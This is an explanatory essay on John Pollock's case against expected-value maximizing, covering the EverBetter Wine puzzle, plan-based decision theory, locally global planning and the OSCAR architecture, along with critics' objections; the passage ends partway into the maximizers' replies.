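# Pollock's argument against maximizing: choices where every option has a better one

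## Choices where every option has a better one

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options whose results may be uncertain. Its standard rule is to choose the best option, meaning the one with the highest expected value, which weights how good each possible result would be by how likely it is. The American philosopher John L. Pollock (1940–2009) argued that rationality cannot require this in general, most fully in *Thinking about Acting* (2006). Part of his argument is that some choices have no best option. He had illustrated that possibility earlier in "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?", an article that PhilArchive lists in *Noûs* for 1983.

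An ordinary fine wine improves with age for a while and then goes bad, so there is a best time to open it. Pollock imagines an EverBetter Wine that "continues to get better forever", in the passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reproduces, and asks when we should drink it. The puzzle is clearest if we assume that there is one bottle, only the quality of the wine matters, and the drinker lives forever and loses nothing by waiting. Whatever day the drinker picks, the wine would have been better a day later.

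### Expected value and the optimality prescription

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, states the standard theory in a form general enough to cover its main versions. An agent has a set of alternative actions and a list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will come about. Each outcome O has a utility U(O), a number for how good it is, and a probability PROB(O/A), the chance that it occurs if the agent performs action A. The expected value of A is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

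EV(A) = Σ U(O) · PROB(O/A)

Suppose first that the drinker is mortal, with a 99% chance of surviving each day, and that the wine is worth n points on day n. A drinker who plans to wait until day 10 has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, of being alive to enjoy 10 points' worth of wine, and otherwise gets nothing. The expected value is about 9.04. Waiting until day 100 has an expected value of about 36.6, but waiting until day 200 has one of only about 26.8, because by then the growing risk of death outweighs the improvement in the wine. The expected value is highest on days 99 and 100, which are exactly tied.

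The standard rule, which Pollock calls the *optimality prescription*, is to choose an action that has no alternative with a higher expected value. The mortal drinker can obey it by choosing either day 99 or day 100, since neither is better than the other. Pollock argues against this rule, which the theory's founders reached from different starting points. Leonard Savage started from axioms about rational choice, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from axioms about preferences among consequences, including lotteries, and Richard Jeffrey from axioms about preferences among states of affairs.

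If the drinker is again immortal, drinking on day n has only one possible outcome, so its expected value is n. Whatever day the drinker chooses, drinking a day later is also possible and is worth one point more, so the optimality prescription does not permit drinking on any day. It does not permit abstaining either, because never drinking is worth 0 and drinking on any day is worth more. The drinker must either open the bottle on some day or never open it, and both violate the prescription.

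This problem arises only when there are infinitely many options. If the list is finite, an agent can go through it, keeping the best option found so far, and will end with an optimal one. Having infinitely many options does not guarantee the problem, since the mortal drinker also had infinitely many days to consider and two of them were optimal. The problem also does not require infinite values, because the wine has a finite value on every day.

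The usual mathematics for handling infinitely many outcomes does not resolve the wine case. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock 2003) describes this method, which replaces the sum with an integral to calculate the expected value of a single action. In the wine case every action already has a definite expected value, but none is the highest. The drinker can still rank any two days consistently, just as any two whole numbers can be ranked by size even though there is no largest one.

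A choice in which every available option has a better available alternative can be called an "ever-better problem," though this is not an established term of Pollock's. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, calls these cases "Ever Better Situations" and gives the example of a genie who offers any degree of well-being one names. The genie's offer requires a single choice at a single moment, so the problem does not depend on waiting. Tucker calls a situation *transparent* when the agent knows precisely what the options are and how they rank. People often settle for less than the best because they do not know their other options, but the immortal drinker is in a transparent situation, and more information or thought would not reveal an optimal day. Tucker counts Pollock's 1983 article among the works according to which one may rationally choose some arbitrarily high option. Other philosophers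 reject this view.

### A maximum and a least upper bound

Pollock says that the wine keeps improving but not by how much, and the amount greatly affects what a drinker loses by stopping. For example, the unbounded wine already described is worth n points on day n, while a bounded wine could be worth 100 − 100/(n + 1) points on day n.

| Drinking day | Unbounded wine | Bounded wine |
|---|---|---|
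| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 9 | 9 | 90 |
| 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 999 | 999 | 99.9 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

A *maximum* is a value that some option reaches and no option exceeds. An *upper bound* is a number that no option exceeds, whether or not any option reaches it, and the *least upper bound* is the smallest such number. For the bounded wine, the least upper bound is 100. Every day is worth less than 100, because the amount subtracted, 100/(n + 1), is always greater than zero. No smaller number is an upper bound, because the wine's value eventually passes it. Day 1,000, for instance, is worth slightly more than 99.9. The bounded wine therefore has a least upper bound but no maximum. The unbounded wine has neither, because its value eventually passes any number.

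The optimality prescription gives the same result for both bottles, since in both cases tomorrow is always better than today. A slightly weaker rule, which requires the drinker only to come within 1 point of the limit, gives different results. For the bounded wine, the shortfall on day n is 100/(n + 1), so the rule selects day 99 and every day after it. A stricter margin of 0.1 selects day 999 onwards, and any margin above zero selects some day. The unbounded wine has no limit, so the rule selects no day.

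On day 99 the two bottles are worth exactly the same. Opening the bounded wine then means forgoing at most 1 point, however long the drinker could have waited. Opening the unbounded wine means forgoing 1 point compared with day 100 and 901 points compared with day 1,000, and the loss grows without limit as the comparison day gets later. For the bounded wine, a defender of maximizing could therefore stop requiring the best option and ask agents only to get so close to the limit that the difference doesn't matter in practice. This would preserve nearly all of what the original prescription was meant to achieve. The same change wouldn't work for the unbounded wine, because its value has no limit to approach. A fixed target of 99 points would pick out a day, but nothing about the wine gives a reason to choose 99 over 990.

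The comparison relies on the sizes of the values as well as their order. The ranking of days from better to worse is the same for both bottles, so the ranking cannot distinguish them. In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock holds that real agents must evaluate outcomes with real numbers and cannot work from a preference ranking alone. His reason is computational and unrelated to the wine example, but a theory that uses real numbers can distinguish the two bottles.

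### Real agents and Pollock's later work

Pollock spent most of his career at the University of Arizona and was best known for work on *defeasible* reasoning, which leads to conclusions that are reasonable to accept now but may be withdrawn if new information or reasoning counts against them. He also wrote software. Pollock's *Publications*, an annotated list on his website, describes the OSCAR project as an architecture for an artificial agent that must function without knowing most facts. A theory of choice meant to run inside such an agent cannot assume unlimited time and memory, and this aim shaped what Pollock wrote about decisions after 1983.

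Unlike some of those writings, the 2002 paper does not reject maximizing. In it, Pollock raises a different problem, which he thought could be repaired. Suppose someone would enjoy a film more than an evening with a book, but can reach the cinema only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the film measures how good it would be to actually go, but ignores the chance that going will be impossible, which plainly matters to the decision. Pollock's remedy is to evaluate actions by a more complex measure, and he shows that this is equivalent to applying the optimality prescription to "conditional policies" instead of ordinary actions. A better measure does not help with EverBetter Wine, because the drinker can certainly open the bottle on any day and the values are not in dispute.

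Pollock explicitly breaks with maximizing in "Plans and Decisions" (2005), in *Against Optimality* (2006), and in the book of the same year. In his abstract for the book, he asks how a person should decide what to do, given the limited mind they actually have. This question concerns *real rationality*, the standards that apply to agents with limited memory, time and reasoning power. Theories of *ideal* rationality describe agents without such limits, and Pollock considered them largely irrelevant to the decisions that real agents face. In a review of the book, Adam Morton explains that Pollock is concerned with limits of memory and calculating power, and that "should" refers to how one could best design an agent with those limits. Whether actual people could follow the resulting procedures, or would find them useful as advice, is a separate question.

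There is still a serious case for starting with ideal agents. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains, physicists begin with models that leave out friction and add the complications later. A philosopher might likewise work out what an unlimited agent would do and then ask real agents to approximate it. The usual objection is that the ideal can be far out of reach. The encyclopedia gives Christopher Cherniak's example of checking one's beliefs for consistency. Just 140 logically independent beliefs have 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, which the encyclopedia says would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years to check.

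EverBetter Wine poses a different problem for the ideal theory. In Cherniak's example, a consistent set of beliefs is still a definite goal, even if nobody can check that they have reached it. The immortal drinker has no such goal, and would still have none with a faster mind. Advice to approximate the ideal choice makes some sense for the bounded wine, where one can get closer and closer to 100, but the unbounded wine has no ideal choice to approximate.

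The abstract of the 2006 book mentions both difficulties, but not the wine example. There Pollock discusses an agent's *master plan*, the result of merging all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The objective cannot be to find a master plan with maximal expected utility (the book's term for expected value corrected for cases like the bus strike), because there may be no such plan, and because real agents could not feasibly find one if there were. An agent with unlimited powers of calculation would still face the first difficulty, which the wine example illustrates, but not the second.

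It is unclear how much the first reason matters outside philosophy, since wines eventually peak and drinkers die, and the optimality prescription gave a sensible answer for the mortal drinker. EverBetter Wine shows that the prescription cannot hold for every conceivable choice, but it gives no reason to stop maximizing where a best option exists and is easy to find. The wider challenge rests on Pollock's claim that ordinary plans resemble the wine, because an agent can almost always improve on them.

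## Pollock's argument that rational agents cannot be maximizers

Pollock bases his case against maximizing in ordinary decisions on an account of planning. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) concludes that finding optimal plans is not the proper aim of decision-making, however optimality is defined. His argument has four steps.

### Step 1: agents should choose plans, not single actions

Classical decision theory evaluates actions one at a time. Pollock describes an agent who must move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Both loads fit at once, but carrying them together might damage the springs. He gives no figures, so suppose that delivering each metal is worth 100, each trip costs 10, and carrying both together adds 20 in expected damage.

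| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Gold alone | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| Silver alone | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| Both on one trip | 200 − 10 − 20 | 170 |
| Two separate trips | 200 − 20 | 180 |

An agent who chooses among single trips will take both metals together, because 170 is more than 90. If there is time for two trips, this is a mistake, because it yields 10 less than fetching the metals separately. Taking the gold alone makes sense only as part of a plan that includes going back for the silver. Pollock concludes that agents should choose plans, and that an action is rational when a rationally chosen plan includes it.

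Actions can also interfere with each other. Pollock's robot delivery vehicle has a low battery and a package to deliver. Charging before the delivery may look best, and so may charging at a cheap station across town. But if the vehicle has other work across town that will fill the afternoon, doing both will delay the package for hours.

A defender of the classical theory can reply that an action's expected value depends on what is likely to follow it, so taking the gold now is worth 180 if the agent will then return for the silver. Pollock rules this out in the 2003 paper by stipulating that an action's expected value is the value of performing it and none of the alternatives. Without that stipulation, the classical theory can recommend the right trip, but the agent must still consider both trips together to work out the value of the first.

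So far nothing counts against maximizing. If we apply the optimality prescription to plans, it selects the two trips. Pollock calls this version of the rule "simple plan-based decision theory" and argues against it in the remaining steps.

### Step 2: an agent can extend local plans without end

Agents mostly make *local plans*, which have a limited scope and aim at one or a few goals. Pollock's example is a rover exploring an unknown planet. It may learn that sand of a certain colour is loose and must be avoided, or see a sandstorm coming and need shelter. If it had to redo all its planning after each discovery, it would get little else done.

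To choose the best local plan, the rover has to know which plans are alternatives to each other, because it can adopt both plans if they do not conflict. Two plans *compete strongly* if carrying out one makes it impossible to carry out the other. They *compete weakly* if merging them produces a plan with a lower expected value than at least one of the originals.

Pollock illustrates weak competition with an office robot that must copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose a delivery adds 12 to a plan's value, and the journey subtracts 2 for office 1 and 4 for office 2. The two plans are then worth 10 and 8. The robot could visit both offices, but only one delivery is needed, so the merged plan would be worth 12 − 2 − 4 = 6. Since this is less than 10, the plans compete weakly.

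Weak competition does not divide plans into separate sets of alternatives. Pollock imagines someone planning a wedding who wants something borrowed and something blue, but not two of either. A borrowed watch competes with a borrowed blue scarf, and the scarf competes with a blue ring, but the watch and the ring do not compete with each other. Pollock therefore restates the maximizing rule to say that one should adopt a plan if and only if it has no weak competitor with a higher expected value.

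The office robot cannot follow even this rule. Suppose recharging its battery adds 5 to the value of any plan, and a further errand would add another 5.

| Plan | Expected value | A competitor that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 10 | Office 2 and recharge: 13 |
| Office 2 and recharge | 13 | Office 1 and recharge: 15 |
| Office 1 and recharge | 15 | Office 2, recharge and another errand: 18 |

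The plans in each row still compete, because merging them would send the robot to both offices. Adding a recharge to the office 1 plan would not by itself create a competitor, because the robot could adopt both the shorter and the longer plan without losing anything. Pollock instead adds the extra goal to the worse delivery, making it part of a better plan. If the robot can always find another worthwhile errand, every local plan has a superior competitor and the rule permits none of them.

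Pollock argues that delivering a document and recharging a battery can count as one combined option even though they are unrelated. His reason is that the gold and silver trips are also unrelated plans with unrelated goals, and the truck example gives the right result only if we allow the agent to combine them.

This answer shows that some combinations must count, but a maximizer could accept them and still insist on comparing only plans with the same additions. If the robot adds the same errands to both deliveries, office 1 stays 2 points ahead. The comparison of 10 with 13 favours office 2 only because one plan includes a recharge and the other does not. To fix the comparison, the maximizer needs a principle for choosing which options to compare, and such a principle is hard to supply. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) argues that an agent's options should contain no information the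 agent is unsure of, yet be detailed enough to distinguish every available act. He finds that these demands often conflict and that existing accounts fail to satisfy both.

### Step 3: no real agent can find the best universal plan

An agent could stop the endless extension by comparing only *universal plans*, which specify what to do in every possible situation for the rest of its existence. It cannot add an errand to such a plan, because the plan already covers everything, and it cannot carry out two different universal plans. The agent could then rank these plans by expected value and adopt the best. Savage considered having agents choose among universal plans, but rejected the idea because the world is too complex.

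Pollock estimates that an agent that notices only 300 features of the world, each either present or absent, can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. That is a trillion situations for every elementary particle in the universe, using an estimate of 10⁷⁸ particles. Human beings take account of far more than 300 features.

This figure is the number of situations, and a short plan can cover a great many of them. "Do nothing, whatever happens" is a universal plan, and anyone can adopt it. Finding the best universal plan, or even a good one, is hard. Pollock accepts that a plan could treat large classes of situations alike, but calls it "preposterous" to think this would let a real agent plan for everything it might meet. He does not prove that it couldn't. His claim is very plausible for a rover on an unknown planet, and he allows that a simple mail-delivery robot might manage with a universal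 plan.

Step 3 also needs a premise about what theories of rationality are for. In the 2003 paper, Pollock says that a correct theory cannot require an agent to do the impossible, so it cannot require real agents to compute universal plans. Someone who thinks that decision theory describes ideal agents will reject this premise and conclude that real agents fall short of the ideal.

### The greasy blocks: an optimum without a universal plan

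The best plan can sometimes be found even when the number of situations is huge. Pollock shows this in *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning* with a puzzle about 300 numbered blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. The player earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. On each of 300 turns, the player can push a button or do nothing. Between turns, the player can pay $1 to see which blocks are still there.

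The best plan is to push each button once and never look. Pollock reports that everyone he tried the puzzle on found this plan quickly, and a short calculation proves it optimal, assuming the blocks are greasy independently of one another. The first push of any button succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53. A block that remains after a push must be greasy, so pushing its button again is worth at most $10 − $2 = $8. No turn can be worth more than $53, so no plan can be worth more than 300 × $53 = $15,900, which is exactly what pushing each button once is worth.

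The same puzzle is too large for a planner that tries to map every situation. Each block can be on or off the table and greasy or clean, which gives 2⁶⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸⁰. A standard method works backwards, finding the best last action for every state, then the best action with two turns to go, and so on. Because the player cannot see which blocks are greasy, the planner must also keep track of what the player knows, and there are more than 10⁷⁴³ possible states of knowledge. It may also have to compare all 300! (about 10⁶¹⁴) orders in which the player could push the buttons, even though they are equally good, while a person leaves the order open. When Pollock surveyed the planning programs of the time, none could solve the puzzle.

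Pollock's explanation is that people need to consider only the situations their chosen plan might lead to. This explains how they can evaluate that plan, but showing that it is the best requires some claim about all the alternatives. The $53 limit on each turn provides such a claim without anyone having to list them. An agent can therefore sometimes maximize over far more alternatives than it could examine.

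Pollock does not regard the puzzle as typical of real decisions. AI researchers call an isolated planning problem with few relevant actions and conditions a *toy problem*, and he agrees that maximizing can make sense for these. But he worries that solutions to small problems may not carry over to larger ones. With only one block and 300 turns, for example, the best plan would involve looking and pushing the button repeatedly, while the best plan for 300 blocks involves neither.

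### Step 4: reasoning may keep improving the master plan

The robot needs a way to compare local plans against a common background without planning for everything. Pollock uses the master plan for this purpose. It merges all of an agent's pending plans. A rover's master plan might include its route, its planned investigations and its plans for emergencies. If none of these local plans covers some situation, the master plan doesn't cover it either.

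This makes a master plan much smaller than a universal plan. Suppose an agent has adopted 30 local plans, each with ten instructions of the form "if C is true, do A". Its master plan contains 300 instructions. If the 300 conditions are independent, a universal plan must cover all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of them. The agent can compare two master plans directly by expected value, which it cannot do with local plans, because each master plan contains everything the agent currently intends to do. If the office robot's other errands stay the same, its master plan is always 2 points better with office 1 than with office 2.

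Pollock argues that a rational agent should not look for the best master plan. His first reason is that a master plan leaves some choices open, and the agent can probably improve it by settling one of them. The best master plan would then have to be a universal plan. But this is not always so. In Pollock's own puzzle about the greasy blocks, the plan leaves the order of pushes open, and settling the order would not improve it.

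His second reason is that the agent's reasoning may never finish. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A search for a proof can run forever without revealing that there is none. Planning involves this kind of reasoning because an agent has to check whether anything will undo the conditions its plan depends on. In his 1998 paper on goal-regression planning, Pollock argues that an agent in a complex environment may have no way to compute all such threats. The agent's conclusions are also defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them, so it may need to reconsider even a plan that seems safe.

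From this, Pollock infers that reasoning may produce "better and better master plans without limit", in which case no master plan is best. But if reasoning never terminates, it follows only that the agent can never finish checking, not that it will keep finding better plans. An agent could find the best plan in the first hour and examine only worse ones forever after. Even if the plans did keep improving, the improvements might get smaller and the plans' quality approach a ceiling, as the quality of the bounded wine does.

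### Whether a best plan exists, and whether an agent can find it

The immortal drinker has no best day to choose. In *Locally Global Planning*, Pollock (2000) describes a different problem, in which a best option exists but is too hard to find. He supposes that an agent has constructed 300 local plans, which it could combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways. That number is finite, so if every combination has an expected value, at least one is optimal, but the agent has no hope of examining them all.

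An agent might also find the best plan without knowing that it is the best. Someone who pushes each button once has adopted the optimal plan for the greasy blocks, whether or not they can prove it. Pollock says that a planner whose task is to find an optimal plan must verify that the plan is optimal. The optimality prescription does not require verification, so an agent can satisfy it by luck.

These differences affect how much a defender of maximizing has to concede. If there is no best plan, nobody can obey the prescription. If there is one but no agent can find or recognize it, the prescription is a poor guide for making decisions, but it could still serve as a standard for judging them afterwards. Pollock says that his main objection is that there will not normally be an optimal choice, and that his secondary objection is that real agents could not be expected to find one.

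### Finite lives and finite memory

The main objection looks weaker given the limits of real agents. An office robot has only so much time and battery power, so eventually it can't add an errand without dropping another. In the example, errands must also add more than 2 points to overcome the advantage of office 1. Suppose the robot's plan already includes office 1 and nearly every useful errand, and the remaining errands together are worth no more than 2 points. Then no plan that includes office 2 can beat it, and the sequence of better competitors stops.

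The same holds more generally. Suppose an agent has one day left and can choose among ten actions each minute. There are 10¹⁴⁴⁰ possible sequences of actions, which is far too many to search but still finite. If the agent can respond to what it observes, there are more possibilities, but still finitely many as long as the possible observations are finite. Memory is also limited. A computer with N bits of memory can store at most 2ᴺ different master plans, so at least one of them has an expected value that no other exceeds, even though the agent's limits make it impossible to find.

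Pollock's 2000 paper contains a possible reply. Pollock argues that any *planning horizon*, a time beyond which the agent need not plan, would be arbitrary, because an agent always has some chance of surviving past any date. If what happens later is valuable enough, it could determine which plan is better.

This reply depends on how valuable the distant future could be. Suppose a robot has a 99% chance of surviving each day and can achieve at most 5 points' worth of goals on each day it survives. All the days after the thousandth add at most about 0.02 points to its expected value, so they can hardly ever affect its choice. The mortal wine drinker also had some chance of reaching any given day, and still had an optimal time to open the bottle. The distant future could rule out a best plan only if the value at stake grew fast enough to offset the falling chance of survival, and there is no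 reason to expect that from deliveries and recharges.

Even an agent with a short life can lack a best option if time is continuous. Someone who wants to leave as late as possible before noon cannot choose the last moment before noon, because there is none. But, as with the bounded wine, they can make the loss tiny by leaving within the last second before noon. A robot with a digital clock avoids this problem because it can choose among only finitely many times.

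For a real rover, then, the objection that Pollock treats as secondary is the stronger one. A best master plan may well exist, but the rover will have to act long before it could find that plan, and the next sandstorm may change which plan is best.

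## Pollock's alternative: act on a good plan and keep improving it

A rover's master plan combines everything it already intends to do. Under Pollock's theory, *locally global planning*, a rover that cannot find the best master plan should adopt a new plan if doing so raises the expected value of the master plan it has. It should then keep looking for improvements for as long as it exists.

### Judging a change by its effect on the master plan

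The simplest case is an agent that has just constructed its first plan. Its only other option is to do nothing, so Pollock holds that it should adopt the plan if doing so is better than doing nothing.

An agent's existing plans can affect the value of a new one. Recharging a battery is normally valuable, but much less so if the agent already plans to replace it soon. A new plan can also make an older, more valuable plan unworkable, and the new plan's own expected value does not include this loss.

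Pollock allows for both effects by comparing the master plan with and without the new plan. If M is the master plan and M + P is the result of adding a local plan P, the *marginal expected value* of P is the difference:

MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) − EV(M)

Pollock's example of a robot truck shows that adding a plan exactly when this number is positive is too simple a rule. Suppose the truck's only plan is to fill up at one petrol station, which is worth 20. It then discovers a cheaper station, and going there instead would be worth 25. Because the truck can fill its tank only once, visiting both would waste a trip and be worth 15. Adding the cheaper station to the master plan therefore loses 5, while swapping one station for the other gains 5.

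Sometimes an agent must also add several plans at once. In the gold and silver example, replacing the combined trip with the gold trip alone lowers the master plan's value from 170 to 90, but replacing it with both separate trips raises the value to 180.

Pollock therefore evaluates changes to the master plan, where a change C can delete any number of local plans and add any number of others. Writing MΔC for the master plan after the change, he defines the marginal expected value of C as

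MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M)

Pollock holds that it is rational to make a change if and only if its marginal expected value is positive. In his 2006 book, he applies the same principle to expected utility, which is corrected for cases like the bus strike.

On its own, the principle is too permissive. If the truck has no plans and knows about both stations, adopting a plan to use the more expensive one raises the value of its master plan from 0 to 20, so this is rational under the principle. But Pollock also says that an agent choosing between two master plans should choose the one with the higher expected value, which here is the one that uses the cheaper station. His 1995 theory had a similar requirement, which Hitchcock describes in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* as adopting a plan expected to turn out at least as well as any competitor under consideration. Pollock's agents therefore may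 not ignore a better plan they know about, but their plan can be rational even if there are better ones they have not found.

### An endless loop of improvements

Pollock presents the procedure as a loop:

1. Start with an empty master plan.
2. Choose a possible change.
3. Try to calculate its marginal expected value.
4. If the result is positive, make the change. In either case, return to step 2.

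The truck might go through the loop as follows, ending with a parcel delivery that does not affect its plans for petrol.

| Possible change | Value before | Value after | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the first petrol station | 0 | 20 | +20 | Adopt |
| Add the cheaper station | 20 | 15 | −5 | Reject |
| Swap the first station for the cheaper one | 20 | 25 | +5 | Adopt |
| Add the parcel delivery | 25 | 33 | +8 | Adopt |

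The loop never finishes, so the truck cannot wait for it before acting. When the truck needs petrol, it follows its current master plan. If it has no information yet about the cheaper station, it goes to the first one, and this is rational even though a better plan exists.

This avoids the office robot's problem, where every local plan had a better alternative. Under Pollock's principle, the robot can adopt the office 1 plan, worth 10 points, and when it thinks of adding a recharge, it can raise the total to 15. It always has a plan it may act on, however many improvements remain.

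The loop does not specify which changes to consider. Most possible changes are useless, so an agent that picked them at random would make little progress. Pollock leaves this choice to planning algorithms and thinks different algorithms may suit different agents.

### Why Pollock denies that this is satisficing

Pollock acknowledges that acting on a plan because it is good enough resembles *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that reaches a set threshold, but he denies that the two are the same. His theory has no threshold, since any plan better than doing nothing is acceptable for the time being. It also requires the agent to replace that plan when they find a better one, while a satisficer would remain content with the original.

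A truck with a threshold of 18, for example, would accept the first petrol station and stay with it even after learning about the cheaper one. With a threshold of 22, it would reject the first station and have no plan for getting petrol unless it discovered the second. Pollock's truck adopts the first station and later switches to the cheaper one.

This contrast assumes that the threshold stays fixed. A satisficer that raised its threshold to 20 after adopting the first plan, and then accepted only something better, would make the same switch as Pollock's truck. But a satisficer's threshold would still mark what is good enough, whereas Pollock's truck settles for 20 only because it has not yet found anything better.

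### Four assumptions that make piecemeal improvement workable

An agent also needs a practical way to find improvements and calculate their value. In his 2000 paper, Pollock suggests that a sophisticated agent might have 1,000 local plans averaging ten steps each, which gives a master plan of 10,000 steps. The program BLACKBOX, which he took to represent the state of the art at the time, could find a plan of 105 steps. An agent therefore could not rework its whole master plan every time it had an idea.

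Pollock's solution is to construct small plans and add them one by one. In *Against Optimality* he bases this on four assumptions, which an agent may rely on until it finds an exception:

1. The rough local plans that an agent constructs normally have positive expected values.
2. The expected value of two plans combined is ordinarily the sum of their separate values.
3. Affordable reasoning will reveal the cases where the values do not add up.
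4. The agent can often repair the conflict in such cases without planning again from scratch.

Rough plans tend to be worth something because the agent builds them from a valuable goal rather than at random. It works backwards from the goal to actions it can already take, a method called *goal regression*. Pollock extends this to goals that the agent may acquire later. For example, someone walking through tiger country might carry a gun in case a tiger appears. The walker can value escape at what it would be worth if a tiger appeared, multiplied by the chance that one will. If escaping is worth 1,000 and the chance is 1%, the goal has a value of 10, so a reliable means of escape is worth carrying if the burden of carrying it is less than 10.

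Assuming that values add up saves most of the calculation. If a parcel delivery is worth 8 by itself, the truck can assume that it will add 8 to the master plan's value, without recalculating everything else. Pollock defends this with the presumptions that further information usually doesn't change a probability and that circumstances usually don't change the value of an outcome. One of his reasons for the presumption about values is that decision-theoretic reasoning would be impossible if values changed too often with the circumstances. This shows that agents need the presumption, but not that it is true. He also argues that circumstances cause value, and that we should not expect one thing to causally affect another unless we have a reason to.

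When plans interfere with each other, their combined value is not the sum of their separate values. One plan may make another less likely to succeed, or make its goal less valuable, as when eating a dill pickle makes the vanilla ice cream that follows less enjoyable. Interference can also be helpful, as when two errands share a journey and take less time than they would separately.

Finding the harmful cases may be hard. A computer could check all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 local plans, and one more plan would add only 1,000 pairs. But three journeys might drain a battery that any two of them would not, and checking pairs would miss this. Pollock assumes that an agent can search for interference efficiently, though he admits that this "remains to be seen". This is his weakest assumption, because he had already argued that an agent may be unable to compute every threat to a plan. He does not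 need the agent to find every conflict, only enough of them that its supposed improvements are usually real.

When the agent finds a conflict, the simplest repair is to change the order of the steps, such as by charging the battery before a long trip. The agent can also add a step that protects the threatened plan. If no repair works, it has to give up one of the plans and look for another way to achieve that plan's goal.

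### What OSCAR did

Pollock's 2006 article presents no working planner that could have tested these assumptions. He says he is "not yet ready to implement" because more theoretical work remains. He had been aiming at such a planner for years. The objective of the National Science Foundation project that supported both this article and the 2000 paper was to develop a decision-theoretic planning system within OSCAR, according to Grantome, a database of research grants.

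In *OSCAR*, a later paper on the architecture, Pollock says that the OSCAR program had been fully implemented since the early 1990s. Its main achievements were in reasoning. On 212 logic problems, it was on average 40 times faster than Otter, a leading theorem prover. It also proved 16 theorems that Otter could not, and failed to prove three that Otter could.

OSCAR could also withdraw its conclusions, as a planner of Pollock's kind must do. Pollock's longer overview of OSCAR describes a test in which the program was given the facts that Jones was alive, that a gun was loaded, and that someone later fired it at him. OSCAR first inferred that Jones would still be alive, because things usually stay as they are. It dropped this conclusion after inferring that the gun would still be loaded and the shot would kill him.

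Pollock did build a simpler planner inside OSCAR. In one sample run, the goal was to know the time, and the starting point was the library. The program worked backwards from the goal, finding that knowing the time required reading the clock, which required being at the clock, which required walking there from the library. Pollock calls the planner "not particularly impressive" and says it roughly matched UCPOP, the existing program he had modelled it on.

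The library example shows that OSCAR could construct plans by reasoning about them, but it does not test locally global planning. OSCAR's planner in that example is a *classical* planner, which looks for a way to achieve a goal without weighing the goal's value against the costs and the chance of failure. It could find a route to either petrol station but would have no basis for choosing the cheaper one.

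Both OSCAR papers describe the decision-theoretic planner as work in progress. Pollock hoped that probabilities and values would help it search more efficiently than a classical planner, but he did not yet know whether this would work. OSCAR also needed sensors and a way to act on the world before it could control something like a rover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* therefore places OSCAR's strength in the "intellectual" side of being a person.

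### Morton's objections

In his review of the 2006 book, Morton questions how Pollock's agents divide their effort. They calculate carefully when choosing small plans, but they keep a loose overall plan of life as long as its results are good enough, which Morton describes as "something vaguely like satisficing". He thinks this combination may often work well but finds no justification for dividing the effort this way. Careful calculation will sometimes lead any limited agent to disaster, so he does not count this as an objection. He asks instead whether Pollock's compromise would produce more bad results than other compromises.

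Morton adds that efficient parts may not make an efficient whole. Pollock can partly answer this, because he judges each change by its effect on the entire master plan. Saving petrol is not an improvement for the truck if the detour ruins a more valuable delivery. But his principle doesn't cover how the agent should spend its time thinking. Suppose someone has 50 hours to improve a career plan worth 100. They could find a small change worth 1 each hour and end with a plan worth 150, or spend all 50 hours reconsidering the career and find one worth 300. Every change in both cases satisfies the principle, even though the second use of the time leads to a far better plan.

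Pollock's OSCAR papers contain two possible replies. One is that agents often lack the information to plan in detail. A person can accept a conference invitation with only a rough plan to fly to Los Angeles and rent a car, and a driver crossing an unfamiliar city chooses lanes only after seeing the traffic. This lack of information is a good reason to leave details out of a large plan, but not to leave its general direction unexamined.

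The better reply is that an agent can think about its own thinking, which Pollock calls *reflexive cognition*. A student who does the easy exam questions first is deciding what to think about next, and someone with a doubtful career plan could decide to reconsider it before attending to smaller matters. Pollock also sees a danger here, since a scientist can use this ability to avoid thinking about problems for a favourite theory. He says that finding the right amount of control will take further thought and experiment, and reflexive cognition was the one part of the OSCAR architecture that he had not implemented. He therefore explains how an agent could adjust the balance but doesn't show that it would do so well.

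Morton's remaining objection is that people make mistakes. A procedure that is efficient when followed correctly may be hard to follow, and Morton suspects he would have trouble with some of Pollock's. Mistakes matter especially when improvements are small. If a change would make the master plan 1 point worse but the agent overestimates its value by 2 points, the agent will expect a 1-point gain and adopt it. A long series of such changes could make the plan steadily worse.

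Pollock's earlier theory offers some help here. Hitchcock explains that it includes "quick and inflexible" modules, automatic processes that people seem to use to compare the values of plans. Someone choosing a petrol station would not have to work through the formulas. Agents also adopt plans provisionally, so they can reverse a mistake if they notice it in time. But the automatic comparisons may be wrong, and a driver who has already gone to the wrong station cannot undo the trip. The objection is less serious for a robot, which can follow a complicated procedure without error, although it may still start from bad estimates.

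## Replies from maximizers and the problem of endless postponement

Maximizers can accept that a rover will never compare every possible plan. Their most direct reply to Pollock's book is that the rover should choose the best of its *salient* options, meaning the ones it has in mind. The rover still maximizes, but over a list short enough to work through.

The reply handles the robot truck well. The truck plans to use the first petrol station, then switches when it learns of the cheaper one. Pollock gets the same result only by adding to his principle a requirement to choose the better of two known master plans.

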